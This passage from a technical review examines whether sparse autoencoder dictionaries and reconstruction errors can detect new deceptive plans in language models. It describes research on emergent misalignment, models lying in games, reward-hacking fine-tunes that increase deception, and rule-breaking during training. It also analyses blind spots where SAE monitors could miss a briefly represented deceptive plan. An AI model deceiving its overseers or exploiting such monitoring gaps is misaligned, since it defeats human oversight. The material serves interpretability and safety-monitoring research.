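| w₁ | One latent fires | One latent fires |
| w₁ + w₂ | Both latents fire | Only the w₁ + w₂ latent fires |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the one on the right never uses more than one latent at a time. Its general latent does not fire on made-up sources.

Chanin and colleagues proved that training also favours every step towards this gap. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder computes the general latent's score with w₁ − δw₂ and the specific latent's with w₂. The decoder uses the directions w₁ and w₂ + δw₁. On a made-up source, the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, which gives

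(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ. If p₁ is the share of activations with only the general feature and p₂ the share with both, the average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

More absorption always lowers this penalty. For example, if the general feature is present in 25 per cent of activations and the specific one in 5 per cent, the penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length 1. In those SAEs, the specific latent would have to fire at √2 instead of 1, and the penalty would be 0.27, still lower than 0.30.

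An experiment with four artificial features at these frequencies gave the predicted result. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. A TopK SAE does not penalize activation strengths, but *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that absorption helps it too, by freeing one of the limited places for active latents.

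Absorption can occur even if the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a version where the specific feature occurred alone in 5 per cent of its appearances, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In another version, where the general feature's strength varied, the general latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. A monitor that ignored weak firings could miss such cases.

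### What this implies for a new kind of deception

Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as an example where latents need to track every case, but their experiments are about spelling. The implications for new deceptions are inferred from the arithmetic.

Take the dictionary that has fully absorbed made-up sources, and suppose the model now deceives in a way that the SAE's training data never included. The activation is w₁ + n, where n has length 1, is at right angles to w₁ and represents what is specific to the new deception. The general latent's score is

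(w₁ − w₂) · (w₁ + n) = 1 − c

where c is the cosine between w₂ and n. If the new deception has nothing specific in common with made-up sources, c is 0 and the general latent fires at full strength. If c is 0.9, it fires at only 0.1, while the latent for made-up sources fires at 0.9. A general latent can therefore miss a familiar kind of deception and still catch an unfamiliar one. The new kinds that it is most likely to miss are those that resemble a kind with its own latent, and in those cases the specific latent gives a roughly correct warning.

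The prospects are worse if splitting has left no general latent. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for made-up sources, w₁ + w₂, and one for concealed test failures, w₁ + w₃, and n is at right angles to the other directions. The result then depends on how the encoder learned to tell the two known kinds apart. If it responds only to w₂ and w₃, neither latent fires on w₁ + n, and even w₁, the part that the model represents as deception, ends up in the reconstruction error. The encoder might instead compute the score for made-up sources with w₁ + w₂ − w₃, and the score for concealed failures with w₁ + w₃ − w₂. Each score is 2 on its own kind of deception, 0 on the other known kind and 1 on the new kind. Both latents would then fire at half strength on the new kind, and a researcher would wrongly read this as a weak mixture of making up sources and concealing test failures.

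Good performance on known cases does not show which of these will happen. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between separating a concept from the rest of the data and fitting it closely. A ReLU latent's flat boundary extends into regions with no data, so the latent can separate all known deceptions from all known honest answers and still fire or fail to fire on a new deception by accident. A looser boundary around the known deceptions would catch more new ones but also raise more false alarms on new but harmless cases.

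A monitor can avoid the gaps by adding up the contributions of all active latents along the general direction, instead of relying on a single latent. In the example with c = 0.9, the general latent contributes 0.1 along w₁ and the latent for made-up sources contributes 0.9, so the total is 1, as it would be for any c from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues suggest similar sums to measure absorption. But taking this sum amounts to reading one known direction from the rebuilt activation, which a linear classifier can do without a dictionary.

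### Whether general latents return in larger dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's size or sparsity won't be enough to solve absorption. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Theorem 3 of their atomic theory implies that a large enough dictionary recovers general and specific features together. The theorem concerns families of three features, a parent and two children, with one child active at a time and never without the parent. A dictionary with m latents recovers every family for which

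pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the parent is active, C is a constant, and T is the total frequency of all families except the m/3 most common. The condition has the same form as the one for unrelated features, but each family takes up three latents.

Recovery here means that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. The latent's direction may differ, because a parent with strength z₁ and a child with strength z₂ can be written in many ways:

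z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ − λw₁)

In this formula, λ can be any number and is unrelated to the sparsity penalty. Full absorption is the case λ = −1, where the general latent's strength is z₁ − z₂. This is zero when parent and child are equally strong, as they always are in the proof by Chanin and colleagues. In Theorem 3, the child can be stronger than the parent. If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 1.5, the general latent would need a strength of −0.5. An SAE's latents can't have negative strengths, so absorption can no longer rebuild every activation exactly. Theorem 3 also assumes that the dictionary can use as many latents at once as there are active features. The two results don't contradict each other because their assumptions differ. Which one applies to deception depends on how strongly a model represents deception in general compared with the particular kind of deception, and on how many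 latents the SAE can use.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a "molecular" model, in which a latent in a small dictionary is often a "molecule" that combines several of the model's true features, or "atoms". Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one latent for them, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and it fires on all pets. With two latents, the best choices are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so neither fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so one latent again fires on all pets. On this account, the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio in Claude's largest dictionary have similar directions because both contain the same San Francisco atom.

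They observed this pattern in SAEs for Gemini Embedding 2. The table shows how often the latent for the prefix "a" fired on inputs with four longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", but the analysis found none for "ah". Its general latent fired on every "ah" input but did not fire on most inputs with the other three prefixes. This is consistent with the inference that a general latent still fires on kinds of input that no specific latent covers. But these inputs were not new to the dictionary in the way a new deception would be.

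Peng and colleagues also tested geography and biological species. For each category in the three hierarchies, they chose the latent and threshold that worked best on labelled examples, then scored them on other examples. Average scores at every level, from general to specific, were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The largest Gemini SAE contains a latent for food, one for potatoes and one for hash browns, so general and specific latents evidently coexist in it.

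Peng and colleagues suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active latents, rather than from SAE size. The SAEs with up to 4,096 latents used 32 at a time, those with up to 32,768 used at most 64, and the two largest used 128. When the smaller SAEs were allowed to use 128 as well, the dip in the "a" latent's performance disappeared. The derivation above also fits this explanation, as does Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. Absorption could then rise with width simply because, at the same L0, a wider SAE has more specific latents to absorb general ones.

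Allowing more active latents can make them less precise, since the letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 fired on many wrong words. Nobody knows how many latents should be active for a given model. Because activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, a limit that suits the start of a long task could make absorption more likely near the end.

The evidence that general latents return also comes only from embedding models. The descriptions of molecules are based on the assumption that the latents of the largest SAE are the true atoms, so they cannot show that those latents have no smaller parts. The percentages in the table are better evidence because they do not depend on that assumption.

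### Training methods that reduce absorption

C2R, the method by Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty that considers many activations together. Take 100 activations, of which 20 contain only the general feature and 5 contain both. The ordinary penalty adds up all strengths, which gives 30 without absorption and 27.1 with full absorption if directions have length 1. C2R instead squares each latent's strengths, adds them over the activations and takes the square root, then adds the results for the two latents:

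without absorption: √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2

with full absorption: √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6

C2R discourages absorption by applying a penalty to each latent and the latent with the most similar direction. The penalty's weight increases with their similarity, so it doesn't affect latents at right angles to each other.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, C2R had the least absorption and splitting of the designs that preserved reconstruction quality. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed activations worse. Jin and colleagues also proved that their penalty rises with the degree of absorption if a certain condition holds, and it held for 88 per cent of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked. They warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. It could, for example, suppress a feature for a rare form of deceit if its direction is similar to that of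 ordinary lying.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by arranging latents in a tree, where a more specific latent can fire only if its parent also fires. On GPT-2, tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents showed less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs. The tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than either, but many of their latents never fired.

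Two latents can fire together without one being a meaningful parent of the other. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for political words look like its child. They therefore also train the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

This kind of tree prevents the gap in the "starts with S" example, because the latent for "short" could fire under that parent only when the parent also fired. The same rule could hide a new deception, because if the general "deception" latent fails to fire, none of the narrower latents beneath it can fire either, including any that would have given a partial warning.

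## What reconstruction error shows about unfamiliar content

When a model represents something that no latent captures, at least part of it usually ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. An unusually large error might therefore be a sign that the latents have missed something new. But SAEs also make sizeable errors on ordinary text, so researchers can use this sign only if they know what those errors contain and how much they vary.

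### Errors that a linear formula can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit two linear formulas and tested the formulas on the rest. The first formula predicts the size of the error e from the activation x:

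‖e‖² ≈ a · x

Here a is a fixed list of weights. The second uses a fixed matrix B to predict the error itself:

e ≈ Bx

The first formula explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in error size, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The second explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors themselves. In most layers, simpler predictors of error size, including the token, the length of the activation and the number of active latents, did much worse.

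Missing features would produce errors of this kind. Suppose a model has three features at right angles and the dictionary lacks the third, which has strength 2 whenever it is present. The error is (0, 0, 2) when the third feature is present and zero otherwise. A matrix B that copies the third entry of the activation x and drops the other two predicts the error exactly. The weights a = (0, 0, 2) also predict the error's squared length exactly, since a · x is 4 when the feature is present and 0 when it is not.

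Errors can also arise when the dictionary has the right direction. Suppose that a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and its latent fires only when the strength is above 1. The error then equals the strength below that threshold and is zero above it. The best straight-line fit of error against strength explains only 20 per cent of the error's variance.

SAE reconstructions also tend to be slightly shorter than the original activations, by about 10 per cent for Gemma Scope, and a linear formula could easily predict this shortfall. But the shortfall would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation. The formula must therefore have captured something else as well.

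### Which errors look like unlearned features

If the linear part of the error consists of features the dictionary has not learned, it should shrink as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues found that it did. They also measured the nonlinear part, which is the share of variance that remains unexplained when the predicted error is added to the reconstruction:

nonlinear share = 1 − (share of variance explained by x̂ + Bx)

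In the middle layers, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew if L0 was held fixed. A higher L0 reduced it. In other layers, it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

By extending these trends to dictionaries larger than any they tested, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts.

| Part of the error | Linear formula predicts it? | Expected change as the dictionary grows |
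|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks towards zero |
| Remaining linear error | Yes | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | No | Stays roughly constant in middle layers |

Only the first part of the error behaves like a set of features that a larger dictionary could learn. The remaining linear error may come from a dense component of the activations, one that is not a sum of a few directions. The SAE itself may introduce much of the nonlinear error by getting directions or strengths slightly wrong, as in the threshold example.

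To check this explanation, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every direction in them. They removed some latents and added known amounts of noise, either to the activations or to the new reconstructions. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the two kinds of noise. But the method did not work as expected on activations built from random directions, so it seems to depend on how a model's features are arranged.

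They also split the error from one SAE for Gemma 2 9B into its linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent. Labels for the second SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less accurate. These gaps are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part could still contain a fair number of real features.

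Engels and colleagues tried to improve on the encoder by running a separate search for each activation, but this reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and hardly changed the nonlinear part. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so some of that error can be traced to the model's earlier computation.

Training on text from the specialised subject had a clearer effect. On medical text, a linear formula predicted the errors of O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs less well than it predicted Gemma Scope's errors. This fits the idea that much of the linearly predictable error on a specialised subject comes from features that a general dictionary never learned. Koriagin and colleagues trained second SAEs on such errors, and the success of those SAEs also supports this idea.

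The split is less informative for a feature that is new to the dictionary. Engels and colleagues fitted B to ordinary text, so a feature absent from that text had no influence on B. If a new plan used such a feature, B might not predict the resulting error except by chance, and a researcher would then mistake a linear feature for nonlinear error.

### Tokens that are always difficult

Familiar content can also produce a large reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's errors by a single number and predicted the size of larger SAEs' errors on each token well. The predictions got worse as the difference in SAE size grew, but the larger SAEs still reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

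*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs with Lorsa, a sparse method for decomposing a model's attention layers. In three layers of Pythia 160M, the two methods' error sizes were correlated across tokens, so tokens that one method reconstructed poorly tended to have larger errors under the other too. The paper suggests that all sparse dictionaries may fit the model's representations imperfectly in the same places. It also mentions extremely rare features and dense or nonlinear components as possible causes.

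A monitor should therefore compare each activation's reconstruction error with the error expected for that activation. The formula for error size gives this expected error from the activation alone, but Engels and colleagues did not test it as a detector of new content.

### How much the errors matter to the model

To summarise how well a model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, researchers often calculate

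loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when zeros replace the activations. This can make a large effect look small. If the original loss is 2, the loss with reconstructions is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13, the SAE recovers 91 per cent of the loss. Yet raising a language model's loss from 2 to 3 does it serious harm. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more telling comparison for GPT-4. With the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE in place, its loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

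In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful for their size. The experiment compared replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction and replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much as the random points. The result puzzled researchers because it suggested that SAEs were systematically losing whatever the model relied on most.

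In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. For example, if all the variation lay in 77 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, only about 10 per cent of a random direction's squared length would lie in those dimensions. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation. In one middle layer, these changes affected predictions about as much as SAE errors did, but the comparison varied considerably between layers.

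Their result explains most of what was puzzling about SAE errors, but the errors still harm the model's predictions. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between two activations is a weighted sum of the model's own features. SAE errors therefore seem to disturb the model about as much as a random mixture of real features of the same length would. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both harm predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers cannot dismiss the nonlinear part as noise that has no effect on the model.

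*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a more reassuring result. The experiment moved an activation in small steps towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. With steps scaled to the distance to the target, this was about step 52 for real activations, 53 for SAE reconstructions of them and 65 for random targets. The model therefore responded to reconstructions almost as strongly as to real activations.

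The size of a reconstruction error can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs only on the part of a layer's activations that a linear formula cannot predict from other layers. On Pythia 1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model predicted text better when their reconstructions replaced the activations of several layers at once.

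*ScopeSAE* (2026) argues that a larger error can be an improvement. Its SAE had a normalised error of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and changed the model's output probabilities more than the TopK SAE did. The paper attributes both differences to its SAE discarding parts of the activation that do not help predict the next token, and reports that the model predicted the correct token better as a result.

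That tradeoff may suit some purposes, but it is bad for auditing. A model may represent an intention to wait before acting long before that intention affects any token, so an SAE of this kind could discard it. A reconstruction that improves the model's predictions also describes a slightly different model from the one being audited.

### Room for a decisive feature

Suppose an SAE typically leaves 20 per cent of an activation's squared length unexplained, and the model then forms a plan that depends on a feature missing from the SAE's dictionary. Suppose also that this feature accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length. That is a lot for a single direction, since the average direction in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, accounts for only 0.04 per cent. Yet even if the SAE misses the feature completely, the unexplained share rises only from 20 to about 21 per cent.

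Nobody would notice this on one token. If the unexplained share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on ordinary tokens, the increase is a fifth of a standard deviation. A researcher would have to average over about 100 tokens before it stood out by two standard errors:

(2 × 5 / 1)² = 100

Comparing each error with its expected size would help. If a formula explained 90 per cent of the variance in error size, the standard deviation would fall from 5 points to 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6, and 10 tokens would be enough to detect the feature. Both figures assume that the errors on different tokens are independent and that the feature is present on all of them. A plan that the model represents only two or three times during a long task could still go unnoticed.

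The direction of the error is more informative than its size. The ordinary error in this example has a length of √0.2, or about 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the missing feature. If ordinary errors pointed in random directions, averaging them over 100 tokens would shrink them to about 0.045, while the feature's contribution would stay at 0.1. The average error would then point mostly along the missing feature. Real errors are far from random, as the linear formulas show, so averaging would work less well on them. Even if it worked, the researcher would still not know what the direction represents.

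Two SAEs with the same total error can also lose very different information. Suppose each leaves 20 per cent unexplained, but only the first drops the decisive feature. A classifier that reads this feature then gets 0 from the first SAE's reconstruction and 0.1 from the second's. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the two reconstructions also have equal sparsity. It proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between what linear classifiers can read from the original activations and from the reconstructions. Users can give more weight to particular classification tasks, which protects the information those tasks need, but they have to choose the tasks beforehand and may miss the feature a new plan depends on.

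### Latents and errors on misspelt text

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar text raises the reconstruction error, the number of active latents, or both. In their cleanest test, they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple children's stories without typos, then trained SAEs on the same stories, so misspelt words were new to both the model and the dictionary. They then chose a share of the words and added one typo to each, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters. They used SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty because a TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents.

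The number of different latents that fired in a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, it was nearly 30 per cent higher than for the original text.

This figure covers a whole passage, so it is not a rise in L0. Suppose that 50 latents fire on each of two tokens. If the tokens share 20 of them, 80 different latents fire in total. If they share none, 100 do, 25 per cent more with the same L0. Typos could raise the count through variety alone, because the same word may appear in several spellings.

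Suresh and colleagues combined the two signs in an "energy score" for each activation:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In the first term, s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data. In the second, zᵢ is the strength of latent i and pᵢ is the share of training activations on which it fires. Rarer latents get more weight, 4.6 for one that fires on 1 per cent of activations and 9.2 for one that fires on 0.01 per cent.

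| Model | Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | Stories | 527.9 |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Small GPT-2 | Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories | 771.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with typos in 80% of words | 858.9 |

The score is better evidence of how strongly rare latents fire than of reconstruction error, although it is meant to balance the two. An activation with the median error contributes exactly 1 through the first term, and doubling its error adds only 1 more. Unless a few activations have enormous errors, scores in the hundreds must come almost entirely from the second term. That term also grows when familiar latents fire more strongly.

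The score detected heavy misspelling very well on the small model. With a threshold two standard deviations above the average for ordinary stories, it identified 99.8 per cent of passages with typos in 80 per cent of their words, and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of ordinary ones. SAEs trained from different random starts gave nearly identical results, even though their individual latents differed. A monitor based on totals could therefore avoid some of the problems that unstable latents cause for labels.

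On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for clean and misspelt stories overlapped more. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the model's much larger and more varied training data, which probably contained many typos. They also added typos to the questions of MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice exam designed so that models cannot have memorised it. With typos in 75 per cent of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, and the number of active latents rose by up to 10.2 per cent. The typos could have caused both changes by making the text harder to read, so the results do not show that the extra latents caused the wrong answers.

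The SAE for Llama was trained on chatbot conversations, so the children's stories were somewhat unlike its training data even before typos were added. A high score on them could therefore mean that the text was new to the dictionary but not to the model. The number of active latents also helped to flag successful jailbreak prompts, which get around a model's safety rules, as unusual compared with unsuccessful ones, separating the two with an accuracy of about 68 per cent.

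### What additional latents mean

Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents "spurious concepts" and conclude that the model itself uses more of them when its input is unfamiliar. But the extra latents may accurately describe the input. A misspelt word has more to describe than a normal one, such as the intended word, the wrong letter and the writer's carelessness. Or the model may use a single direction that the dictionary lacks, which the SAE approximates with nearby latents.

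The last of these affects both signs. For example, suppose a missing feature has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and strength 1, and each latent lies along one axis.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| One for the feature itself | 1 | 0% |
| All four axes | 4 | 0% |
| Two of the axes | 2 | 50% |
| None of the axes | 0 | 100% |

A feature missing from the dictionary can raise the number of active latents, the reconstruction error, or both, depending on which other latents the dictionary contains. A monitor therefore has to track both, but neither measures how much of the content is new to the model.

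Koriagin and colleagues' results include a case where the two signs conflicted. When they moved from general text to chemistry, their SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained much less of the variance, but its average L0 fell from 50 to 47. On Russian text, where the SAE explained even less, L0 rose to 57. Someone looking only at the number of active latents would have judged the chemistry text more familiar than the general text.

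The number of active latents depends on the dictionary as well as the text. After they retrained the whole SAE on UN debates, the average L0 fell from 56 to 50 on the debates and rose from 50 to 81 on general text. The language model and the texts did not change. The dictionary suited to the debates used fewer latents and reconstructed the activations better, so at least some of the extra latents must have been substitutes for directions the original dictionary represented badly. The test would be worth repeating with misspelt stories. If an SAE trained on typos described the same activations with fewer latents, the "spurious concepts" would mainly be artifacts of the old dictionary.

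A text can also activate more latents without containing any new concept when a feature is curved. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B spread such features over many latents, each covering a small region. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire on years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. A text that mentions many different years would therefore activate many latents for what is arguably one familiar concept.

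It is uncertain to what extent this happens in real models. In the simulations in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents much sooner when the points of a curved feature also varied in distance from the centre. The paper does not settle whether the features of language models vary this way.

### A new plan in familiar words

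Heavy misspelling changes almost every word of a passage, but a model that plans to deceive its overseers could write ordinary prose or code, and the plan might affect only a few activations in a long task. Even on the small model, scores for stories with typos in a fifth of their words overlapped considerably with scores for clean stories. An average over a whole task would probably be even less sensitive to a plan that the model represents only briefly.

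False alarms are just as likely a problem. Shakespeare scored higher than stories with typos in half their words, so a harmless change of style can raise the score more than many errors do. An AI agent might set off the alarm by opening an old file in an unusual format, but not by deciding to conceal a failed test. To find out whether the score responds to plans, researchers would need pairs of tasks with the same subject, style and wording that differ only in what the model intends.

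Simpler measures might work as well. Suresh and colleagues compared their score with the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no dictionary and measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to the usual variation in each direction. The two were almost unrelated at a typo rate of 20 per cent, but their correlation was 0.66 at 80 per cent. So when text is very different from familiar text, an SAE may partly repeat what a method that needs much less computation can detect. In subtler cases, an SAE has the advantage that someone can look up which rare latents fired.

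A low error offers little reassurance, because nearby latents can reproduce a missing feature with no error, as with the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-dimensional example. Mistakes are also more likely if the dictionary did not recover the model's features. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cui, Zhang and colleagues report a theoretical analysis in which standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Some features shrink and others vanish from the reconstruction. If a model combines many features at once while planning a deception, a good reconstruction of its activations may be especially weak evidence that the labels are right.

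## Dictionaries applied to deception and other unexpected behaviour

The most direct evidence on new deceptive plans comes from researchers who applied an existing dictionary to a misbehaving model. The evidence is stronger if they trained the dictionary and labelled the relevant latents before the behaviour appeared. If they found a latent by comparing known good and bad examples, they have shown that the latent was involved in the behaviour, but not that someone using the dictionary would have noticed the behaviour.

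Templeton and colleagues raised hopes for such uses in 2024. Their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for deception, power-seeking and treacherous turns. In a small demonstration, they told Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had. When they set a latent for internal conflict to a high value, Claude replied that it still knew the word. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents alone, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

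Later studies examined models that misbehaved. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked at how models lied in a game and responded to insider tips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored the model during training.

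| Behaviour | Source of the dictionary | Older than the case? | How researchers chose latents | What the latents explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers after training on bad advice | GPT-4o base model, pre-training text | Yes | By comparing models, with labels added later | Steering with one latent caused or suppressed them |
| Lies in a game | Public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | By existing labels | Very little |
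| Trading on inside information | SAEs for Llama 8B and 70B | Yes | By comparing responses | Trades and refusals had different latents |
| Rule-breaking by Claude Mythos Preview | A snapshot of the model from late in its training | Unclear | Mostly by concepts listed beforehand | Latents flagged real episodes, with no count of misses |

### Malicious answers after training on bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same result with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank.

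To find what had changed inside the models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and measured how malicious the answers became. For the most effective latents, they used the greatest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. This left ten latents, which they labelled from the text that activated each one.

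The strongest of the ten latents fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it "toxic persona". Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and decreasing it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned versions. How much its activation rose also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

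Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text. A character who gives dangerous advice about cars might also approve of robbing banks. Training on the advice strengthens the whole character, including the parts that have nothing to do with cars. As a further test, they took the original GPT-4o and raised only the toxic persona latent. The model then predicted all the bad-advice datasets better and almost all the good-advice ones worse, which supports the explanation.

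This is strong evidence for the recombination view. The behaviour surprised researchers, but a dictionary trained on the base model already contained latents that could produce and suppress it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds support by extracting a persona direction before any misaligned version of the model exists, then testing that direction's role by intervention, with matched random controls.

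However, different training datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single latent reproduced any of them. Raising the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while raising a satire latent did increase factual errors. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers or code also gave a mix of malicious and incoherent answers, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, but a monitor that relied on that latent alone would have missed it.

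### Finding the latents without the test questions

Wang and colleagues already knew about the malicious answers and had questions that would bring them out. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, using 100 examples from each of nine datasets. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. The other six latents ranked between 316th and 795th or fell outside the top 1,000. In a random ordering of 2.1 million latents, a given latent would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of reaching the top 100.

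An auditor who read the top 100 labels would therefore have seen the four most important latents, but might not have recognised them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar comparison on several models. Most of the 200 features that changed the most seemed unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play rose in every model, while those for refusal and empathetic language fell. An auditor who noticed this would have good reason to test the model further, but could hardly have predicted that it would advise robbing a bank.

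A latent's activation can also change before the model's behaviour does. When only 5 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona latent's activation had risen substantially, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

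In another experiment, which comes closer to a deceptive plan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to get credit for it. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive in other ways, such as confidently answering questions that required tools it did not have. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model, even though the researchers had selected that latent for its link to a different kind of misbehaviour.

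They then compared latents on the questions that had revealed the deception. One latent whose activation rose also activates strongly on conversations in which one character deceives another, and increasing it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model more likely to give the false answers about tools. A dictionary trained on ordinary documents therefore contained a latent that affected the model's own deception, but the researchers found it only after they had seen the model deceive.

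Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. The fine-tuning was brief, so most of the model's representations probably stayed the same, and the misbehaviour was one of the largest internal changes. Neither is necessarily true of a plan that a model forms once during a long task.

### New and reused features after fine-tuning

A dictionary trained on the original model can describe a fine-tuned one only with the original's latents. If the fine-tuning on bad advice had added a new direction, the ranking could not have included it. A crosscoder gets around this by learning a single dictionary from the activations of both models. Each latent has one strength z but two directions, u for the old model and v for the new one. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

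x_old ≈ z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

x_new ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

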